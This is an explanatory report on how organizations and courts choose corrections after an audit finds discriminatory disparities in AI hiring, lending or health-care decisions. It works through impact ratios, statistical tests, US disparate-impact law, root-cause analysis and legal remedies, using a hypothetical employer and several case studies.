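# Choosing Corrections After an AI Audit Detects Discrimination

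## What an audit finds and what a correction can change

An AI audit is a systematic check for unequal treatment or unequal results, either in an AI system's decisions or, when AI is used to do the checking, in decisions of any kind. Employers, lenders and regulators use these audits to learn whether a hiring screen, pay system or lending model produces worse results for one sex or racial group than for another. The usual result is a disparity, which is a measured difference in results between groups. A disparity may come from unlawful discrimination, a real difference in qualifications, who applied, or a mix of these, and its size can be the same in every case.

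Choosing a correction is separate from detecting discrimination. Someone has to decide what to change in the decision rule, whether the people it already rejected should get a job or money, and how much money. In the United States, these decisions draw on discrimination law, much of it written long before anyone screened résumés by machine, and on newer research into models that perform the same task with smaller disparities.

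### Two kinds of audit

The more familiar kind of audit examines an AI system. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The term covers roughly any software that scores or screens candidates and substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an auditor must at least calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The employer then publishes a summary. The required calculations use only the tool's results, so an auditor can complete them without looking inside the model.

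In the other kind of audit, AI examines decisions that may have been made entirely by humans. A company might use software to search ten years of salary records for pay gaps between men and women that remain after accounting for job and experience. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, the law professors Kim and Eisler (2026) suggest that an algorithm-led search could make detecting unjustified disparities depend less on the examiner's discretion or ideology. This is a proposal rather than a result, and someone still has to choose which factors the software accounts for.

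Whether a model or a person made the decisions affects how they can be corrected, because a model can decide last year's applications again under a different rule and a manager cannot. Kim and Eisler base their main argument on the fact that an algorithm applies the same criteria to every input and that anyone with access can run it again with something altered. Large language models answer with some randomness, but their behavior across many answers is stable enough to test. Kim and Eisler cite an experiment that ran about 361,000 résumés through well-known models and found consistent racial and gender disparities. Rerunning past decisions requires the old version of the model. If a vendor has updated its tool since then and kept no copy, reproducing those decisions may be nearly as hard as reproducing a manager's.

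### Measuring the disparity

The calculations from here on use a hypothetical employer. Its AI screen processes 10,000 applications, 6,000 from group A and 4,000 from group B, and advances 2,520 people to the next round. Managers then hire one in five of those who advance from each group, for a total of 504 hires. A corrected screen would still advance 2,520 people, but with 180 more from group B and 180 fewer from group A.

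| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 | |
| Current screen advances | 1,800 (30%) | 720 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Corrected screen would advance | 1,620 (27%) | 900 (22.5%) | 0.83 |

The percentages are selection rates, meaning the share of a group's applicants whom the employer advances, hires or approves. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group rate, so the current screen's ratio is 18 divided by 30, or 0.60. New York's auditors use the same formula, with a variant for tools that give scores instead of a yes or no, according to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*.

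The managers hire equal shares of those who reach them, 360 from A and 144 from B, so the ratio among hires is also 0.60 and the whole gap comes from the screen. Real hiring is seldom this simple. Later rounds can widen or close a gap, so an auditor who measures only one stage may not have measured the final result.

In US employment law, the usual first test of whether a ratio is too low is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under the federal regulations, enforcement agencies will generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact and a higher one as no such evidence (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The current screen falls far below this threshold, and the corrected one passes. But the rule has only ever been a starting point. The EEOC, which enforces the main employment discrimination laws, called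 it "merely a rule of thumb" in *Select Issues* (2023), guidance on AI hiring tools that it has since taken off its website. The agency now plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

Courts often prefer a test of statistical significance, which checks whether chance alone could plausibly have produced the gap. If the current screen had picked its 2,520 people without regard to group, group B, which makes up 40% of the applicants, would have received 1,008 places on average. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much chance moves that figure up or down, is about 21 places. The screen advanced 720 people from group B, which is 288 below expectation, or about 13.5 standard deviations, too large a gap to attribute to chance. Chance produces a gap of two standard deviations or more, in either direction, about one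 time in twenty, and the Supreme Court's rough threshold, from a 1977 case on jury selection, is "two or three".

The corrected screen would advance 900 people from group B, which is 108 below expectation, or about 5.1 standard deviations. It passes the four-fifths rule but fails the statistical test by a wide margin. In a small pool, a screen can fail the four-fifths rule but pass the statistical test. If an employer advances 15 of 50 applicants from one group and 9 of 50 from another, the ratio is also 0.60, but the gap is only about 1.4 standard deviations, well within the range of chance.

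The two measures disagree because the ratio describes how large the gap is relative to the better-off group's rate, while the significance test describes how confident one can be that the gap is more than noise. For a gap of a given size, that confidence grows with the number of applicants. With the invented employer's 10,000 applicants, a difference of less than two percentage points would reach two standard deviations. Under the 1978 guidelines, a ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a ratio below 0.80 may not count if the numbers are small. An employer that buys a screen from a vendor therefore has reason to ask which test supports the vendor's assurance that the tool is fair, as the EEOC guidance advised.

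A published ratio has other weaknesses. Under DCWP's rules, an audit may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the figure on a company's website may mostly describe other companies' applicants. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and is not allowed to infer missing race or sex.

Even if the 0.60 is reliable and the invented employer has posted it, Local Law 144 requires no particular action in response. DCWP says this explicitly and refers employers to the anti-discrimination laws to work out what they must do. Even the duty to audit has been weakly enforced. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

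### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal anti-discrimination law for employers, prohibits two kinds of discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Software can do this too. The EEOC sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over a program that automatically rejected applicants because of their age, a trait protected by a separate federal statute. The case settled in 2023 for $365,000.

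Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms a group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The EEOC gives the example of a physical agility test that every applicant must pass and that screens out far more women than men. The test is unlawful if the job does not require it.

One set of results can support findings of both disparate impact and intentional discrimination. The US Justice Department's *Case Timeline and Court Decisions* covers a suit over two written exams that New York City gave to aspiring firefighters. In July 2009 a federal court held that the exams had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants and that the city could not justify them as job-related. In January 2010 the same court held that the city's use of the exams was also a pattern of intentional discrimination against Black applicants. An appeals court set aside the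 second ruling in 2013 and sent the question of intent back for trial.

A disparate-impact claim moves through three steps, and the burden of proof changes hands on the way. (The federal government has given up bringing such claims, on the strength of a Justice Department opinion of June 2026, but the statute itself still stands.)

1. The people bringing the claim must show a disparity and tie it to a particular employment practice.
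2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another rule or model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt.

An audit of an AI screen helps most with showing the disparity, and Kim and Eisler have a strong point here. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action covering about 1.5 million women, largely because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion and the plaintiffs could not identify a common way they had used it. A single screen applied to every applicant is much easier to identify as the practice being challenged. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a maker of hiring software, a federal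 court called the company's AI recommendation system a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action.

The audit is much less help with the other two steps. To justify its screen, the invented employer would need evidence that people who score well do this job well, and selection rates don't measure job performance. The corrected screen looks promising as an alternative because it advances just as many people with a smaller gap, but the audit doesn't show whether the 180 people it would add would perform as well as the 180 it would drop. The 1978 guidelines call for the procedure with less adverse impact only where the two are "substantially equally valid", meaning about equally good at picking people who can do the work.

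### What a court can order

Proving discrimination does not by itself correct it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) classifies the ways challenges to algorithmic decisions fail. One category, "Standards Without Remedies", covers cases where people win their challenge but get no correction. For example, a credit bureau might admit an error but leave the record unchanged.

Courts in discrimination cases have a fairly settled set of tools for avoiding that outcome. The firefighter court divided them into compliance relief, compensatory relief and affirmative relief in a preliminary order of January 2010, a week after its ruling on intent. Most organizations that discover a disparity are not under a court order, and what they may do voluntarily can differ from what a judge could order. The division is still useful to them because each kind of relief repairs a different thing and depends on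 different facts.

Compliance relief stops the unlawful practice and puts a lawful one in its place. For the firefighters, that meant ending the old exams and developing a new one. For the invented employer, it would mean retiring or repairing the screen, which requires knowing what in the screen produces the gap. The cause might be one input, such as an unbroken work history, the past hiring decisions that the model learned from, or a cutoff set higher than the job requires. An impact ratio of 0.60 is consistent with any of these, and it doesn't show whether a replacement will choose capable people.

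Compensatory relief aims to put the people the practice has already harmed as nearly as possible where they would have been without the discrimination. It can include back pay, a job offer or the seniority they would have built up. This requires a baseline, a description of what would have happened if the employer had used a lawful screen, but an audit describes only what did happen. It also requires identifying the people who were harmed. The current screen turned away 3,280 people from group B. A lawful screen would have turned most of them away too, and managers would have hired only about one in five of those it advanced. The audit's table of rates doesn't show which applicants lost a job, which lost only a chance at one, and which lost nothing.

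Affirmative relief goes further than ending the practice and paying its victims. A court may set targets for hiring from the excluded group or require the employer to recruit from it. Because such measures can benefit people the employer never wronged, the firefighter court reserved them for discrimination that is intentional or otherwise egregious. The invented employer's audit can't show whether its discrimination was intentional, because the same 30% and 18% could come from a designer who set out to exclude group B or from one who never checked. To tell these cases apart, a court would look at design documents, internal messages, any earlier warnings, and what the employer did after receiving them.

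## Finding what causes the disparity

The right repair for an impact ratio of 0.60 depends on its cause. If the invented employer's screen cuts off long résumés, someone has to fix the software that reads them. If the screen was trained on biased hiring decisions, it needs to be trained to predict a different outcome. If the gap comes from which jobs people applied for, changing the screen may do little to narrow it.

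The search usually starts with selection rates at every step, not only the last. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) did this for Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance, so an audit of hiring alone would have found no clear disparity. But in real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies and only 14.6% of those shortlisted. For full-time jobs in all sectors, the agency shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men.

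An audit can identify the step where a disparity arises without identifying its cause. Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the search platform and the agency's analysts, because the vendor kept its matching logic secret and nobody recorded the analysts' search terms.

### False alarms and very small groups

Splitting results by step, job type, sex, race and age produces dozens of comparisons, and some will look bad by chance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses 26 separate groups in a simulation. If each group is tested at the usual 5% level, a perfectly fair system has about a 74% chance of failing at least one test.

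Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they run more tests. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Suppose an auditor tests ten groups and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, with the other six above 0.05. Without a correction, the auditor flags the four groups below 0.05.

- The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to audits, sorts the p-values and compares them with 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on up to 0.05. It flags everything up to the last value that passes, which here means three groups. This limits the expected share of flags that are false.
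- Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.005 and the next with 0.0056, and stops at the first failure. It flags one group. This limits the chance of even a single false flag.

Benjamini-Hochberg seems the better choice when a flag only starts an investigation, since a false flag takes up some staff time. Holm makes more sense if a flag leads directly to a change in the model.

Neither procedure helps when a group is too small to test. As auditors define groups more finely, the uncertainty in each estimate can exceed the disparity itself, which *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls a resolution limit. Barcelona Activa forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers in five years, but the data held only 285 such records. At the forwarding rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, the agency would have forwarded only one or two, so zero is weak evidence of a disparity.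 The shortlisting figures are much stronger evidence, because the agency shortlisted about 10 of the 285 and would have shortlisted 34 at the men's rate.

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose four responses to a measured gap: fix it, collect more data, keep monitoring, or do nothing for now. The choice depends on the size of the gap, its uncertainty, the number of people in the group, and the losses from acting or waiting. In their simulations, this rule cut the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. The invented employer's overall gap, at 13.5 standard deviations, clearly calls for a fix, but its gaps by job or age might not.

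### Who applies

An impact ratio covers only people who applied. To see who is missing, an auditor can compare the applicants with local workers who have the relevant qualifications. People aged 55 and over were 15.6% of Barcelona's labor force, but the agency's data contained none of them. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether they had never registered, whether searches or employers had excluded them, or whether someone had cut them from the dataset. If they never registered, the correction is outreach, or a change to the advertisement or application form.

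A gap can also arise when the groups apply for different jobs. Suppose the invented employer's screen advances 36% of applicants for one kind of job and 12% for another, regardless of group. If three-quarters of group A and one-quarter of group B apply for the first kind, the screen advances 1,800 people from A and 720 from B, the same totals as in the audit. Calculating the ratio separately for each kind of job would reveal this, because both ratios would be 1.0. The employer would then have to ask why the groups applied for different jobs, and whether its recruiters had steered them.

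### Missing or faulty data

A model can also treat groups differently because it receives worse information about one of them. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) found this when they reconstructed a published system for moderating TikTok videos. The system reads only the first 64 word pieces of each clip's speech and on-screen text. Its software splits Vietnamese into more pieces than English, so those 64 pieces cover less of a Vietnamese clip.

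The gap was statistically significant at the input but not in the final decisions. The largest difference in the share of harmless clips wrongly flagged was about eight percentage points, between English clips and those whose language the software couldn't identify. This was based on 2 errors among 12 harmless clips and 4 among 46. The researchers could test the input on all 790 clips, so a fault there was easier to detect.

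For a hiring screen, the equivalent test is to count blank, misread and cut-off fields by group, restore the missing information where possible, and score those applications again. If the gap shrinks, the correction is to repair the form or the software that reads résumés, and the model may not need to change.

Sometimes group membership itself is missing, as sex was in 24% of the Barcelona records. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 US enforcement actions and describes a common workaround, estimating race from surname and address. These estimates add errors, so an auditor who relies on them should account for that uncertainty when calculating the impact ratio.

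### The outcome the model predicts

A well-known example of a badly chosen outcome comes from health care. US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to find patients for programs that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, but at the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

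The algorithm predicted health care costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and to how doctors treat Black patients as likely reasons. Accurate predictions of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

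To test whether the prediction target causes the disparity, an auditor compares people from different groups who have the same score on both the outcome the model predicts and the outcome its user cares about. Here, Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs but different levels of illness, so the correction was to change the target. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with total cost as the target and 26.7% with active chronic conditions.

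The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing cost with an index that combined health and cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a cut of 84%. The paper's most quoted figure, a rise in the Black share of automatic enrollments from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation that swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The simulation used hindsight about who was ill, so the rise shows the size of the problem rather than what a retrained model achieved.

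Checking a target may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that could pick the less biased outcome in this health care example using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

A hiring model trained on managers' past choices has a similar weakness, because it predicts whom managers liked. The invented employer could take hires with equal model scores and compare them on a more independent measure, such as sales or error rates. It would have that measure for only 504 people, none of whom the screen rejected.

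### Inputs that stand in for group membership

Even when a model leaves out race or sex, other inputs, such as zip code, can act as proxies for it. One test is to try to predict each applicant's group from the model's inputs. If this works, the inputs contain information about group membership, but the model may not use it. A more direct test is to change the suspected proxy and score the application again.

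*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) looks for the cause of a disparity one applicant at a time. The method sets the applicant's protected traits and their known proxies to the advantaged group's values, leaves the qualifications unchanged, and reruns the model. It flags every decision that changes.

Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system and so trained stand-in models on two public datasets. The main one, Adult, consists of US census records, and an income above $50,000 counted as "advancing". The model received sex, race and whether the person was 40 or over, along with education, working hours and type of employer. Ranking decisions by how much the model's score changed identified those that flipped with a detection score of 0.963, against 0.672 for a baseline that flagged people by group. The detection score is the probability that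 a randomly chosen flipped decision ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The 0.963 mostly shows that large changes in score tend to change decisions, because the same re-scoring also defines which decisions count as flipped. Nobody compared the flags with an outside judgment about which decisions were discriminatory. The method still looks useful for choosing which cases to review first. Reviewers found half of the harmed applicants (those whom the model rejected but would otherwise have advanced) by checking 1% of decisions, compared with 32% when they chose cases by group. To find 80% of the harmed applicants, they had to check 34% of decisions.

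Barach also tested automatically reversing every flagged decision. On the Adult dataset, the impact ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449 for sex and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race, both still well short of 0.80. A gap remained because resetting the protected traits doesn't change education or working hours, which the method treats as legitimate qualifications but which also differ by sex and race.

Much of the improvement also came from taking approvals away. The method flagged 8.0% of all decisions. Rejections that would become approvals made up only 0.90% of all decisions, so the other 7.1% must have been approvals that would become rejections, possibly because older people earn more in this dataset and the method re-scored them as younger. By Barach's figures, the share of people approved would fall from 12.8% to about 6.6%. The men's rate would drop from roughly 18% to 8%, while the women's would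 rise from about 1.4% to 3.6%. This is largely leveling down, closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off.

Barach sends flagged cases to human reviewers instead of correcting them automatically. The method finds only the proxies that someone has listed, a flag is not a legal finding, and acting on a mistaken flag could harm the applicants the detector was supposed to protect. Real employers' screens may also have no field for race or sex to reset, so someone must first decide which inputs are proxies and which are qualifications.

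The obvious correction is to remove the proxy, though if it also predicts performance, the employer may need to search for a replacement model. Sometimes removing a proxy improves predictions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of predicting crime from arrest records. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, that person probably committed fewer offenses but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighborhood to the model therefore improves predictions of arrest but can worsen predictions of crime. The paper's rule is to drop an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it correlates with the recorded outcome and the real one in opposite directions. The real outcome is usually unobserved, so applying the rule requires assumptions about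 it.

### The cutoff

Moving the cutoff can change the impact ratio even when the scores stay the same. Suppose the invented employer's scores form bell curves of equal width in both groups. If 30% of group A and 18% of group B are selected, group B's average score is about 0.4 standard deviations below group A's. A cutoff that advanced 80% of group A would then advance about 67% of group B, for a ratio of 0.84. A cutoff that advanced only 10% of group A would give a ratio of about 0.47.

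Auditors can test the cutoff by recalculating the rates at a range of cutoffs and checking how well people just above each one do the job. If those people do it comfortably, the cutoff is probably higher than the job requires and the correction is to lower it. Managers would then have more people to interview. The ratio can also make this correction look more effective than it is. In the example, the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.84, but the gap between the rates grows slightly, from 12 to 13 percentage points.

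Decision-makers may also hold one group to a higher standard. The economist Gary Becker proposed checking for this by comparing results among those approved. If Black borrowers repay more often than White borrowers, the lender may have demanded more of them. But *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) shows how this comparison can mislead. Suppose a lender approves anyone at least 90% likely to repay. If White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants either a 99% or a 50% chance, the lender's Black borrowers will repay more often even though it uses one standard for everyone. Comparing people close to the cutoff avoids much of this problem, if there are enough of them. If the standards do differ, the correction is to apply the same one to everyone.

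### Human overrides

The last possible cause is the person who accepts or overrules the model. An auditor can test for this by comparing the actual decisions with those the model's scores alone would have produced. In the health care case, doctors decided whether to enroll many of the patients the algorithm referred to them, and 19.2% of the patients who ended up in the program were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%, so the doctors corrected very little of the algorithm's bias.

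The hypothetical employer's managers hire one in five candidates from each group, so they don't change the gap. Where overrides do widen it, the usual correction is to set written criteria and require reasons for each override, which also creates the records needed for the next audit. Barcelona Activa's analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody can now check whether they did.

### Which differences to control for

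Many of these tests compare people who are alike in some respect, and the choice of which factors to hold equal can create or erase a disparity. Leaving out a factor that legitimately affected decisions can make a fair process look discriminatory, an error called omitted-variable bias. Included-variable bias is the opposite error, in which controlling for a factor that contributes to the discrimination can hide it.

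*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court case that established disparate-impact law, shows how controlling for a variable can hide discrimination. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the jobs. As Jung and colleagues explain, comparing only workers with the same education would have made the racial gap look smaller, even though the diploma rule caused it.

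Credit scores are more disputed. New York regulators investigated the Apple Card over alleged sex discrimination and found no unlawful discrimination. Their evidence included a regression, a statistical comparison that holds chosen factors equal. The bank cited factors such as credit score, debt and income to explain the decisions that individual applicants had complained about. But in a suit against the tenant-screening company SafeRent, rental applicants argued that credit scores carry the effects of past discrimination into new decisions, and that the scores are of little use in assessing tenants whose housing vouchers guarantee the rent. According to Chien and colleagues, SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change its screening of voucher holders.

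Jung and colleagues propose a compromise called risk-adjusted regression. It uses all the available information to estimate how likely each person is to repay a loan, or to do a job well, and then compares people with equal estimates. A zip code therefore counts only as far as it helps predict the result. The last step is to calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Applied to 2.2 million New York police stops, the method showed that officers searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than White pedestrians who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The disparities were substantially larger than in an ordinary regression with every available control. But the method depends on measuring the right result. If Obermeyer and colleagues had used cost as the measure of need, they would have found little bias.

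Even a control that predicts performance may reflect earlier discrimination. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, ran a field experiment on successive rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more when workers were inexperienced, which made it harder for workers facing discrimination to get experience, and later employers rewarded experience heavily. An audit of a later employer that controlled for experience would miss this part of the gap. Controls can greatly reduce the measured gap. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimates that Black workers earn $2,230 a year less than White workers with the same background characteristics, and $3,740 less when the comparison also counts differences in those characteristics.

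Statistics cannot decide whether an employer should be held responsible for the other $1,510. An auditor can still look for likely causes by running the comparison with and without each control. If the invented employer's gap shrinks sharply among applicants with equally continuous work histories, work history is a likely cause of the disparity, and the employer should check whether it predicts good work. Controlling for the screen's own score would be useless because everyone above the cutoff advances, so the gap would disappear however biased the score was.

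## Whether to equalize outcomes or correct the process

The invented employer's corrected screen would still advance 27% of group A and 22.5% of group B. Some people would make no further corrections, because the faulty rule is gone. Others would say the employer has only narrowed the gap. The two sides disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, so measuring the gap more precisely would not settle the question.

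### Two arguments about the remaining gap

The process argument locates the wrong in the decision:

1. An employer wrongs people when it judges them by a protected trait, or by a barrier that the job doesn't justify.
2. A gap between groups can be evidence of such a defect, but the gap is not itself a wrong.
3. Repairing the rule and compensating the people it harmed therefore corrects the wrong.
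4. The employer may accept whatever gap remains.

The outcome argument begins before anyone applies:

1. Past discrimination shaped the schooling, wealth and work histories that applicants have today, and the data that models learn from.
2. A rule that uses this information accurately, with no defect of its own, passes some of the earlier harm on.
3. The people who lose out as a result are still paying for someone else's wrong.
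4. An institution that can reduce this harm at a reasonable cost should do so, so the employer should keep narrowing the gap after it has repaired the rule.

There is good evidence that rules can perpetuate the effects of past discrimination without discriminating themselves. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose model never receives an applicant's race. The model learns that people who use certain shops and banks, or live in certain neighborhoods, default more often. Those facts predict default partly because of segregation and unequal inherited wealth, so the model produces a racial disparity even though it works as its designers intended. In the hiring experiment, Bohren and colleagues similarly found that early discrimination reduced the experience that later employers rewarded.

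It is harder to show why this employer should remedy harm done by schools, banks or other employers. Philosophers distinguish corrective justice, under which whoever caused a loss owes the victim a remedy, from distributive justice, which concerns how a society should share benefits and burdens regardless of who caused the current distribution. The argument for correcting the process relies mostly on corrective justice. The argument for equalizing outcomes can rely on it too if the employer caused the earlier harm. Otherwise, it requires a distributive principle and a reason to apply that principle to one company's hiring.

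Equal selection rates also fit poorly with most theories of distributive justice, which concern individuals. Nobody can divide 504 jobs equally among 10,000 applicants. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, suggest connecting the two by first deciding what each person should ideally receive, then checking whether departures from that ideal fall more heavily on one group. For example, if jobs should go to the people who would do them best, an auditor would ask whether the screen's mistakes harm group B more than group A. On this account, a gap in selection rates matters when it reveals unevenly distributed mistakes and could otherwise be harmless.

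Lawyers have a related dispute. Supporters of the anti-classification theory, often called colorblindness, think the law should stop institutions from sorting people by group for any purpose. Others hold the anti-subordination theory, under which the law should stop practices that keep a group in a lower position and may let institutions consider race to help undo that position. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls critical race scholars' argument that formally colorblind rules hid large structural inequalities. The Supreme Court has moved toward anti-classification, and Banks and colleagues fear that its constitutional reasoning could threaten even an employer's ability to choose between models based on their results by race.

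Anti-classification is narrower than the process argument. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* didn't classify anyone by race, but it is still wrong under the process argument because people could do the jobs without a diploma.

### The "rightful place" compromise

In the 1960s, US courts had to decide how much of the effects of past discrimination an employer must undo once it stopped discriminating openly. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave a leading answer in *Local 189, United Papermakers and Paperworkers v. United States* (1969), a case about a paper mill in Bogalusa, Louisiana.

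The mill employed about 950 white and 250 Black workers. Until 1964 it kept them on separate promotion ladders, and almost all the jobs on the white ladders paid more than the best-paid job on the Black ones. In 1966 the company merged the ladders but went on promoting whoever had spent longest in the job just below the vacancy. That rule didn't mention race, but a Black worker with twenty years at the mill had no time in a formerly white job because the company had never allowed him to hold one.

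The court considered three responses, with labels it credited to a 1967 *Harvard Law Review* note, *Title VII, Seniority Discrimination, and the Incumbent Negro*:

- "Freedom now" would have given Black workers the jobs they would already have held without discrimination, displacing the white workers in them.
- "Status quo" would have ended explicit discrimination and left its effects alone.
- "Rightful place" let Black workers use all their years at the mill when competing for the next vacancy, but removed nobody from a job.

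The court chose the rightful-place approach. Workers still had to advance one job at a time and be able to do the work, and total time at the mill counted only when a Black worker hired before 1966 was competing for the job. The court reasoned that only actual victims would benefit. Inventing seniority for new Black employees might have benefited some who had never suffered discrimination by this employer.

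Rightful place also left some effects of past discrimination uncorrected. Segregated schools had denied many Black students the chance to learn typing, but the court said an employer could still require secretaries to type. The mill's promotion rule had no comparable justification, because the company's own expert accepted that the mill could operate safely under other systems.

The outcome argument was more successful in *Gaston County v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided the same year and the Fifth Circuit cited. The justices refused to let a North Carolina county restore a literacy test for voters, even if officials ran it fairly, because the county's segregated schools had given Black residents an inferior education. A plausible reason for the difference is that the county was responsible for those schools, while an employer usually isn't responsible for a typist's schooling.

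Later rulings narrowed *Local 189*. *Labor Law- Seniority Rules* (London, 1978) explains that a genuine seniority system became lawful even if it perpetuated discrimination from before Title VII. The Fifth Circuit also allowed layoffs by seniority that removed every Black worker from a workforce, where the employer had hired fairly for more than ten years and the people laid off had not themselves been victims of discrimination. Relief remained available to people with claims of their own. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that minority applicants whom a discriminatory employer had turned down after Title VII took effect were presumptively entitled to relief. The employer could rebut this by showing that it had rejected a person for a reason other than discrimination.

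For the invented employer, the rightful-place approach would mean offering upcoming jobs to the people from group B whom a lawful screen and the managers would have chosen. The 504 people already hired would keep their jobs. This approach would justify closing the remaining gap between 27% and 22.5% only if the employer's own discrimination also caused it.

### Equal totals and an unfair step

An employer might try to leave a biased step alone and compensate at a later one. The invented employer could have managers hire 28% of the group B candidates who reach them and about 17% of those from group A. Each group would then receive about five jobs per 100 applicants, for an overall impact ratio of 1.0. But the 3,280 people from group B whom the screen rejected would be no better off.

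The leading case on this approach is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Four Black employees of a state welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. They had to pass a written exam to keep those posts, and they failed. Overall, 26 of 48 Black candidates passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), an impact ratio of 0.68. The state had apparently set the pass mark low to reduce the gap.

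About a month before trial, the state promoted 11 of the Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the white ones (13.5%), so the final result favored the group that the exam had disadvantaged. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense.

The Court disagreed, by five votes to four. Title VII protects "any individual" from being deprived of opportunities, and promoting other Black candidates did not help the four who had failed the exam. The state would have to show that the exam measured skills related to the supervisor's job.

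Justice Powell, dissenting, identified a tension in this reasoning. The four employees had used group pass rates to show that the exam was discriminatory, yet the Court would not let the state answer with group promotion rates. Powell thought some public employers would respond by dropping tests and adopting "simple quota hiring". He also noted that an employer could avoid the ruling by making the exam score one factor in a single overall decision, and might then promote fewer Black candidates than Connecticut had.

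That last point matters for software, because a model can combine dozens of factors into one score, leaving no separate exam to challenge. The invented employer's screen can still be challenged as a separate step, since it rejects people before a manager sees them. *Teal* supports the process argument's claim that the wrong happens to individuals at a particular step. But the Court still used unequal results to find the suspect step, so the ruling does not support an employer that wants to ignore outcomes altogether.

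### Why fairness measures conflict

Repairing the process can be compatible with equal results, but the two goals conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of each group would succeed if selected.

Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 50 from group A and 30 from group B would do the job well. A screen advances 80% of the capable applicants and 20% of the others in each group.

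| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Capable and advanced | 40 | 24 |
| Not capable but advanced | 10 | 14 |
| Total advanced | 50 | 38 |

In both groups, the screen wrongly rejects 20% of capable people and wrongly advances 20% of the rest. But it selects 50% of one group and 38% of the other, an impact ratio of 0.76, so it fails the four-fifths rule.

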